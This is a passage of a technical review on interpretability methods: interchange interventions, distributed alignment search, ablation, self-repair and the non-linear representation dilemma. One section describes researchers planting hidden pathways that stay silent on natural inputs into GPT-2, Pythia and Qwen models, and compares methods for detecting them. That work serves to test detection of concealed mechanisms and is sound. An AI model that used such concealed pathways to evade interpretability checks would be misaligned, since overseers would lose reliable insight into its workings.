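| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the intervention | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

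Both answers change to A, so the intervention looks completely successful from the answers alone. But in one case the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. In the other it comes from unit 1, which the network also uses for some real A inputs.

An intervention may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a signal representing context. With unit 3 active, the answer is still A when the context signal is weak, but it switches to C when the signal exceeds 0.75. No natural state gives C at that level. To rule out such effects, researchers would have to test an intervention in every possible context, which is infeasible.

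### Keeping interventions close to natural states

Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a penalty to the training of DAS. For each intervention, they average natural states that already have the values the intervention should produce, and use this average as a target. In the puzzle of the two pairs, if an intervention should produce "first pair same, second pair different", the target is the average state for inputs of that kind. The search then has to find an intervention that produces the right answers and keeps the altered state near the target.

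In a replication of earlier work on Alpaca, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a simple network with ten classes, a version of the penalty that applies only to the dimensions DAS changes reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignment maps trained this way on one group of classes also worked better on another group.

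The penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance does not rule out a hidden pathway, and they tested the targeted version only in simple artificial settings. An average of natural states may itself be unnatural. In their network with classes A and B, the average A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), gives zero in all three units, so the network would classify it as B.

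They also had no general method for telling whether a particular departure is harmful. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a program that attempts this for reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots. When a patch produces a state far from natural ones, the program marks it as probably harmless if it has little effect and as pernicious if the effect is large. This is a reasonable warning sign, but the effect may also be large because the patch changed something the network uses.

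### Hidden pathways with a known location

Testing such methods requires cases where the right verdict is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting hidden pathways in four language models: GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion). One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", and the other was to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet".

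A planted unit reads the network's state x at a later layer and computes

a = u · x − b, or zero if this is negative

where u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any prompt in their test set. The unit is therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes the state past the threshold turns the unit on, and it then pushes the model towards an answer.

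They built four kinds of pathway:

- Silent pathways add new units that push directly towards an answer.
- Hijacking pathways drive one of the model's existing neurons.
- Distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its normal range, so that only the combination is unusual.

After each intervention, the researchers could switch the planted units off. If an intervention gave the predicted answer only while those units were on, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism. The study covered about 1.4 million interventions.

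### Measuring distance and testing later layers

Liu and Chen then asked whether any method could identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, without information about where the pathways were. An obvious method is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. Another, proposed by Grant and colleagues, adds the unusual part of the altered state to ordinary states and checks whether the output changes.

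Their own test looks at what happens later in the network:

1. Record the range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that give a particular answer.
2. Perform the intervention, and note the answer and how far its score is ahead of the other answer's.
3. Repeat the intervention while holding every later neuron within its natural range for that answer.
4. Divide the loss in the lead by the model's typical lead on ordinary prompts.

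Suppose a model's typical lead is 4, and an intervention puts "she" ahead of "he" by 3. If "he" is ahead by 1 once the neurons are back within their ranges, the loss is 4 and the result is 1. In that case, the decision depended heavily on activity that does not occur when the model naturally says "she".

The table shows the chance that each method gives a higher score to a random wrong-mechanism success than to a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 means the method does no better than guessing. Each range covers all four models and both tasks, and the middle column combines silent, hijacking and distributed pathways.

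| Method | Neurons outside their natural range | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance adjusted for natural variation | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Adding the unusual part to ordinary states | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later neurons within range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Matching later activity to similar natural runs | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

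Measured by distance to the nearest natural state, successful interventions that used the wrong mechanism often tended to look more natural than those that used the model's own. On the "he" or "she" task, this was true for every model and every kind of pathway, with the measure scoring below 0.5 each time. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Adjusting for how much natural states vary in each direction, as Nadaf's program does, helped in some cases and made little difference in others.

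Distance measures also flag harmless changes. When Liu and Chen set each measure to catch 90% of the pernicious interventions in a small artificial network, it also flagged between 93% and 100% of the changes that had no effect on later layers. Their own test flagged none of these, since such changes cannot reduce the lead.

The high scores for holding neurons within range partly reflect how the researchers built the pathways. A silent neuron's natural range is zero, so holding it within range switches it off, which is almost what the researchers did to determine the right verdict. Liu and Chen describe these pathways as a sanity check and treat in-range pathways as the real test. On in-range pathways, holding each neuron within its range scored 0.70 or less on the three larger models.

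A variant replaces each later layer's activity with the closest match based on 30 similar natural runs, which can reveal unusual combinations. It raised the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. It scored 0.48 on Qwen's "he" or "she" task, where no method did reliably better than guessing.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

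Liu and Chen also ran DAS on the altered models. The table shows the share of successful DAS interventions in which planted pathways supplied more than half of the new answer's lead.

| Model | "He" or "she", neurons outside their natural range | "Is" or "are", neurons outside their natural range | "He" or "she", in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 17% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16% |
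| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25% |

On the "he" or "she" task, between 81% and 100% of successes relied mainly on planted pathways whenever these pushed neurons outside their natural range. DAS trains only on answers, and the planted pathways were usually easier to use than the model's own mechanism. On the "is" or "are" task, DAS mostly used GPT-2's natural signal, which is strong.

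Liu and Chen gave the pathways a large effect on the answer, so their results show what the search does when a convenient shortcut is available, but not how often training creates one. The results still establish that interchange intervention accuracy can be high even when the account of the mechanism is almost completely wrong, which is the danger Makelov and colleagues described.

The researchers made the test harder by barring DAS from the direction it had found in the unaltered model and from the 32 directions in which the state varied most. On the "he" or "she" task in GPT-2, the interventions found by this restricted search still changed 12–26% of answers when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their natural range. Every success relied on those pathways.

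In a further experiment on GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of the ordinary search's successes that depended on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was far less useful for the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still used planted pathways. Liu and Chen did not test the penalty on larger models.

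### Models with nothing planted

The same test gave a much more reassuring result on unaltered models. Liu and Chen counted a successful intervention as suspicious if activity outside the natural range supplied more than a typical lead. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for patching a whole activation, adding an average difference, and ordinary DAS. In most combinations of model, task and method, none were. These methods also produced no suspicious successes in Qwen. The analysis included the two-name task on which Makelov and colleagues had found their misleading direction.

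When the researchers barred DAS from its original direction and from the single direction of greatest variation, it still changed 24–33% of Pythia-6.9B's answers, depending on the task. Again, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. A success outside the expected directions therefore does not by itself show that a hidden pathway is at work. Liu and Chen think the model's real signal extends over more directions than the search excluded, which fits Wu and colleagues' view of distributed representations.

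Qwen was the exception. With the direction of greatest variation excluded, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on the "he" or "she" task. All came from interventions at the last word of the prompt, which pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range and involved no normally silent neurons. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot independently confirm the verdict. Holding neurons within their usual range can also exaggerate the loss if later layers react to the restriction.

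To find out what the check could miss, they applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathways pushed neurons outside their natural range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within that range. The low rates in unaltered models are therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that push neurons outside their natural range on these tasks, but almost no evidence about pathways that use unusual combinations of normal activity.

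The check also covered only MLP neurons at the last word, so it would have missed a pathway through attention or at another position. Liu and Chen intervened only on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place to search. This method has not yet been used to test how common misleading directions are inside MLP layers, where the original dispute began.

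## What the size or absence of an effect shows

Researchers usually compare the effects of interventions to find where a network keeps some information. They treat the place with the largest effect as the best candidate and disregard parts whose removal changes nothing. Both inferences can fail because the parts of a trained network often push the output in different directions and change their behavior when other parts are altered.

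### A part with more effect than the whole

The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods by how far their interventions move a language model's answers on 29 grammatical tasks. Its baseline, whole-state patching, copies the entire state at a chosen place from the source run, without any training. In the published results, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction to copy, scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as this baseline, depending on model size. The baseline already copies that direction along with the rest of the state, so the higher score may not mean that DAS isolates the concept more cleanly. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask where the extra effect comes from.

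A network with a state of two numbers shows how it can arise. Suppose the output is

output = 3 × first number − 2 × second number

and every input gives both numbers the same value, 0 for the base input and 1 for the source.

| Copied from the source | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First number | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Second number | (0, 1) | −2 |
| Both numbers | (1, 1) | 1 |

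Changing the input itself raises the output by 1. Copying only the first number raises it by 3, because the second number, which normally lowers the output, does not change. Without intervention, the two numbers are always equal, so the first is not a purer record of the input than the second.

Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the same arithmetic holds in general "to first order", that is, if the output responds in proportion to changes in the state. Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w list how strongly the output responds to each entry of the state. Copying the whole state changes the output by w · Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

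(w · d)(d · Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

which is greater than w · Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. In the toy network, where w is (3, −2) and Δ is (1, 1), the maximum is about 3.05.

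The angle between w and Δ in the toy network is 78.7°, which is close to the median measured in real models. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output. By their formula, one direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state at that angle.

### Changing only the objective

Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks as the source's answer becomes more probable. It keeps shrinking even after the intervention has matched the effect of the real input, so training favours directions that exclude whatever was making that answer less probable.

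To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained DAS from the same starting points, replacing the cross-entropy objective with a squared error that is lowest when the intervention has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They compared the two objectives at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly that effect. The comparison covered 1,168 combinations of model and task, using fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the effect of replacing the input in 1,103 combinations, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. With the squared error, its effect differed from that of replacing the input by a median of 3.0%.

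A change of noun does not explain why DAS exceeds whole-state patching. Some CausalGym pairs change the noun as well as its number, as from "minister" to "senators", so whole-state patching could understate the effect of number by also copying something that pushes the other way. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs that changed only the number, DAS exceeded whole-state patching by about as much as before. Those pairs still cannot separate number from other features of plural nouns.

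Interventions inside the network give more varied results. The table shows results for one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as it completes a review that calls a film "sweet" and says the writer "cherished" it. An effect of 1 is as large as the effect of replacing the whole review with one of the opposite sentiment. The last column shows how much of the learned effect disappeared when the researchers kept later attention as it was in the base run.

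| Place | Learned direction | Whole-state patching | Learned effect lost with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |

At "sweet", the learned direction does about what the network does. At "cherished", most of its effect comes from changing how later layers attend to a word, and copying the word's whole state does not cause that change. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, much as DAS readily used the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen had planted. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04.

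The result also depended on the choice of target. Training with a squared error towards the effect of replacing the whole input still produced an excess at most places, because a single place normally carries only part of that effect. The learned effect came close to its target when the researchers instead used the effect of replacing the whole state at that single place.

They propose a check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

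1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger result.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this figure. If it is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the place.

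They also advise repeating the intervention with attention fixed. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

Control labels and uncertainty estimates change how to read some published results. CausalGym's selectivity score subtracts a method's score on arbitrary labels from its score on the real labels. By that measure, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models. Another team had reported a sentiment direction that scored 109.8% where whole-state patching must score exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, the uncertainty ranged from 85% to 137%, so the excess over 100% may be chance.

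A ratio above one does not show that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov, Lange and Nanda accepted as genuine in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual vector (140.7% against 123.6%). The reference can miss an effect that the network produces only through three or more regions together. Interchange intervention accuracy can also fail to reveal an excess, because it measures whether the answer changed but not by how much.

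### Where a fact is and where to edit it

People who edit what a model knows have often assumed that the place with the largest effect is the right place to make the change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact:

1. They added random noise to the subject's vectors, for example those for "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model lost the answer.
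2. They copied undamaged activations from a few adjacent MLP layers into the damaged run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. This method is called causal tracing.
3. Separately, they used ROME to make the model give a false answer, and scored the edit at several layers.
4. They checked whether edits worked better at layers where tracing had found more of the fact.

The tracing results did not predict edit success. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

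ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and with paraphrased prompts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing helped most when they edited the model's response to the same noisy input that tracing uses, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

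Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up a fact over many layers, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others hold. In their view, tracing still shows where the model carries a fact during normal processing, but where an edit would work best is a separate question. Makelov, Lange and Nanda later found that some ROME edits act like patches along a misleading direction, which may also help explain the mismatch.

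### Networks that compensate for damage

Ablation can also understate what a part does, because the rest of the network may compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with values from other prompts.

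McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in that token's score.

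This model developed such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would make backups useful.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

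Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that partly compensate for the removal of a head. In one, later neurons stop counteracting the head once it is gone. Suppose a head adds 10 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. If the head is removed and the neuron stops responding, the score falls by only 3. They found that a small number of neurons often did much of this repair, and that different neurons did it on different prompts.

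The other mechanism is a side effect of the ablation and involves no backup. Before the output step, the model divides its final state by a number proportional to the state's length. A head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the state, so removing it shortens the state, and dividing by the smaller number enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. For one head followed only by the rescaling, replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the right token's score.

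The problem is less serious for researchers who only want a list of important parts. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair, but borderline ones may be wrongly included or left out. Rushing and Nanda also question whether a head has one "true effect" if it contributes a lot but the network can replace it completely.

Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The two contributions had an average similarity of about −0.2, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite. Interventions showed that a layer corrects more strongly when the previous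 layer contributes more. Patrawala and colleagues think this may help explain why steering often needs extreme values, like the tenfold increase that made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. If later layers partly cancel an edit, its effect will look weak even when the network normally relies heavily on the information that was changed.

### Two causes of one effect

An ablation can miss a cause even if nothing in the network adjusts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. A test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause, because the bottle still breaks. Backup heads resemble a different case, preemption, in which one rock hits first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment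 later.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as logic gates. An OR gate is on if at least one input is on, an AND gate is on only if both are, and an adder sums its inputs.

| Inputs | OR | AND | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second on | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

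When both inputs of an OR gate are on, switching off either one alone leaves the output at 1, while switching off both changes it to 0. Someone who tested the inputs separately would conclude that neither matters, although together they fully determine the output.

Starting with both inputs off avoids the mistake, because switching on either one then takes the OR gate from 0 to 1. With an AND gate, switching off one input when both are on changes the output, but switching on one when both are off does not. In a network, researchers call these two procedures noising, which puts values from an altered input into a normal run, and denoising, which puts normal values into a run on the altered input. Most automated searches for circuits use only noising. If such a search tests connections one at a time and discards those that seem not to matter, it will discard whichever input of an OR gate it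 tests first and keep the other, which is then essential.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both procedures. They assign connections that only noising finds to AND gates, those that only denoising finds to OR gates, and those that both find to adders. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with the task of choosing between two names. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two, while for adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. Part of the OR result follows from the sorting, because noising had missed these connections. A more informative result is that the connections into an OR gate nearly always came from parts with the same function, while AND gates combined different functions.

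The circuits that Chen and colleagues found with both procedures reproduced the model's answers no better than those found by noising alone. A circuit can therefore score highly for matching a model's behaviour while leaving out half of an OR gate.

How often this happens in large models is uncertain. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in one, and that several causes of the same effect usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. Testing every combination would be impractical. Even GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

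A part can also have a role without affecting the final answer in the cases tested. In Mueller's example, a falling boulder causes a hiker to duck, and ducking saves the hiker, but the hiker would also have lived had there been no boulder. An earlier study of a small language model, Pythia-70M, had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but the circuit it reported showed nothing feeding into that feature. By measuring effects on the feature itself instead of on the next token, Mueller found earlier features for particular numbers, for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences, which show how the network builds up the information. Mueller suggests that missed causes might also help explain why the places that interventions identify are often not the best ones to edit.

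### One transistor at a time

McGrath and colleagues note that ablation resembles standard methods in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried such methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and recorded whether each game still started.

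Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the three games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all of them. Just under 400 transistors remained, and about half of them each stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game, but a researcher who did not know how the chip worked might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording concluded that a transistor's importance to one game is only indirect evidence of its function and is unlikely to carry over to other games. The lack of an effect also does not show that the 1,565 are useless, since another program might need them or another part of the chip might make up for their loss.

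One reply is that the experiment was too crude to count against intervention in general. It fixed each transistor in a single state, never tested combinations, and recorded only whether a game started. An interchange intervention could instead take the contents of a register, which holds a number the chip is working on, and copy them from one run to another. If the chip then produced the sum expected from the copied number, the experimenter would have learned what the register does. For neural networks, Mueller similarly recommends using varied inputs, switching parts on as well as off, and searching over groups of parts where possible. But to copy a register, the experimenter must already have some idea which transistors belong to it and how they encode a number, and disabling transistors one at a time does not reveal that.

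## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

Researchers usually search for an alignment map to find out how a neural network encodes a variable, and what they find depends on which maps they allow. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that allowing every reversible map lets researchers match almost any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. Hidden pathways and self-repair can make interventions misleading, but the theorem is a problem even when every intervention has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts.

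### Five assumptions

For interchange interventions, the theorem states that any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network if five conditions hold:

1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that would make the network give it.
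4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task, so its ordinary answers agree with the algorithm's.

Most networks that researchers study come close to meeting these conditions. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability one, if its activations are exact numbers rather than the rounded ones a computer uses. They also compared the states of a small trained network on 1,280,000 random inputs and found no two identical. The third condition fails in some language models, which have tokens that no final state can make the top choice, but this seems to be rare.

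The fifth condition limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. Within that limit, the theorem covers every account of how the network gets from its inputs to its answers, including accounts that are plainly wrong.

### A map that makes the comparison

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and reports whether they are the same. Its state at some layer consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the digits are the same and −1 if they differ, so the network has finished comparing them by this layer. The second identifies the input (1 for 0, 0; 2 for 0, 1; 3 for 1, 0; 4 for 1, 1). Later layers use only the first number.

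Now take an algorithm that has stored the first digit in a variable V but has not yet compared V with the second digit. To match the network to this algorithm, we give each natural state two new coordinates, both equal to its serial number. The input 0, 1 has the state (−1, 2), which becomes (2, 2). The first coordinate stands for V, so 1 and 2 mean that V is 0, while 3 and 4 mean that V is 1. An interchange intervention copies this coordinate from the source to the base. With 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, the result is (4, 2).

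No input produces (4, 2), so we can choose which state of the network it corresponds to. The 4 means that V is now 1, and the 2 means that the second digit is 1, so the algorithm predicts "same". We therefore assign (4, 2) to an unused state that makes the network answer "same", such as (1, 42). For the base input 0, 1, the full list is:

| Source input | Coordinates after copying | Algorithm's prediction | State we assign | Network's answer |
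|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 2) | different | (−1, 12) | different |
| 0, 1 | (2, 2) | different | (−1, 2) | different |
| 1, 0 | (3, 2) | same | (1, 32) | same |
| 1, 1 | (4, 2) | same | (1, 42) | same |

The other base inputs work the same way, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. But the network doesn't compare anything after this layer, and the comparison comes from the map. A map with different assignments would match the same network to an algorithm that stores the second digit instead.

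The general proof uses the same two steps at each layer. It first gives every natural state new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify that state. It then assigns every combination of coordinates that only an intervention can produce to an unused state that gives the right answer. There are always enough unused states, because if one state clearly produces an answer, so do all the states close enough to it. These states form a continuous range, so there are more of them than there are interventions, which could be listed one by one.

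Building such a map requires complete information about the network's states and its responses to them. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". Their theorem shows that the map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training could find it from limited data, or that a map found this way would work on new inputs.

### An older argument about stones and programs

Putnam and Searle had made a similar objection to early accounts of what it takes to run a program. A stone in the morning sun has a different temperature each minute. If a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, we can label the stone's first temperature A, its second B, its third A and its fourth B. Under these labels, the stone goes through the program's states in the right order, although nobody would say it runs the program.

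Chalmers's causal requirement also covers situations that did not arise. The stone fails it because the labels for one morning's temperatures do not determine what would have happened if the stone had been in another state.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as an even stronger argument of the same kind, because it applies to a definition that already includes Chalmers's requirement. In the example of the two digits, the relabelled network responds correctly to every change in V. As with the stone, we chose the labels to fit, but this time they also covered the altered runs.

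Geiger, Harding and Icard think that ruling out such matches would require something beyond causal explanation, such as an independent theory of what the internal states represent. They also suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network in the terms of any chosen algorithm, although the method may be impossible to carry out in practice.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

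To find out whether training can discover such maps, Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS) on the puzzle of the two pairs. They compared three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the search only chooses which ones to copy.
- Linear maps rotate the state, as in the original experiments.
- Non-linear maps are themselves neural networks, of a reversible kind, with up to ten layers.

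With linear maps, the results resembled the original ones. The algorithm that checks both pairs and the one that checks only the first matched the network well in early layers and much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched almost perfectly at every layer, including the third, where the linear results might have led a researcher to conclude that the separate relations were no longer available. The most complex maps achieved an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

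The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm had a single variable, which recorded the order in which the names appeared. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on all four models before training, when the models' weights were random.

Sutter and colleagues also matched the algorithm to the two smaller models after training, though less well than before it. They suggest that late in training, the states of small models may become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for a map to extract. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The models could not do so, so the maps must have supplied much of what they lacked.

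The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before the model had learned anything. Linear maps improved roughly in step with the model and neared a perfect score only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe the model stores the variable linearly, but they say they cannot formally justify the inference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

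### Where the search failed

The third algorithm for the two-pairs puzzle only stores the first object before working out the answer. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1,280,000 interventions, it scored no more than 55% on those same interventions. When they trained it on 1,000, it scored over 99% on them. The map could memorise the smaller set but was not powerful enough to fit the larger one.

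The likely reason is that the network's states retained only a faint trace of information about the first object. In the first layer, the closest states for inputs with the same two relations were about 20 times closer together than the closest states for inputs with different relations. In the third layer, they were about 45 times closer. A map that recovers the object has to magnify these tiny differences.

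Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this difficulty as evidence that the required maps are contrived, and write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but the maps for the other two algorithms and for the name task were easy enough to learn that the problem arises in practice.

Another experiment is more encouraging. In the main name experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the search no longer found a match in the random version of the largest model. In the trained version, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps scored reasonably high. The stricter test therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, and the random model's earlier perfect score seems to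 have depended on memorising names.

### Two algorithms for one network

In most experiments, nobody knows which algorithm the network really uses. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks to use a particular one. The task involved three pairs of objects, and the answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. Two algorithms solve it:

- The first works out whether the first and second pairs both match (P) and whether the second and third both match (Q), then answers "yes" if either is true.
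- The second works out whether the second pair matches (R) and whether at least one of the other pairs does (S), then answers "yes" if both are true.

To train a network to use P and Q, the researchers performed interventions on chosen neurons and adjusted the network until its answers agreed with the first algorithm. They did the same for R and S. Then they froze each network and tested it against both algorithms. From the second layer on, the approximate results were:

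| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for P and Q | IIA for R and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| P and Q | Non-linear | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| R and S | Linear | 65% | 100% |
| R and S | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps could hardly distinguish the two. If the second pair does not match, P and Q are both false, whether or not the other pairs match. But the second algorithm still depends on those other pairs, because changing R to true should give "yes" only if one of them matches. To predict this from a network trained to use P and Q, the non-linear map had to rely on leftover traces of the objects.

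Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that explanations of small networks are often not unique. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary of that work, several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match different parts of its state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that there can be more than one alignment map between a given network and algorithm. Some of this is harmless, as when one algorithm is just another with a variable left out. But P and Q make different predictions about what the network would do after an intervention, and a researcher who trusts the non-linear maps would have to accept both algorithms.

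### Keeping the maps linear

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the "non-linear representation dilemma". Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, a match is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Nobody has a principled rule for choosing a limit between these extremes.

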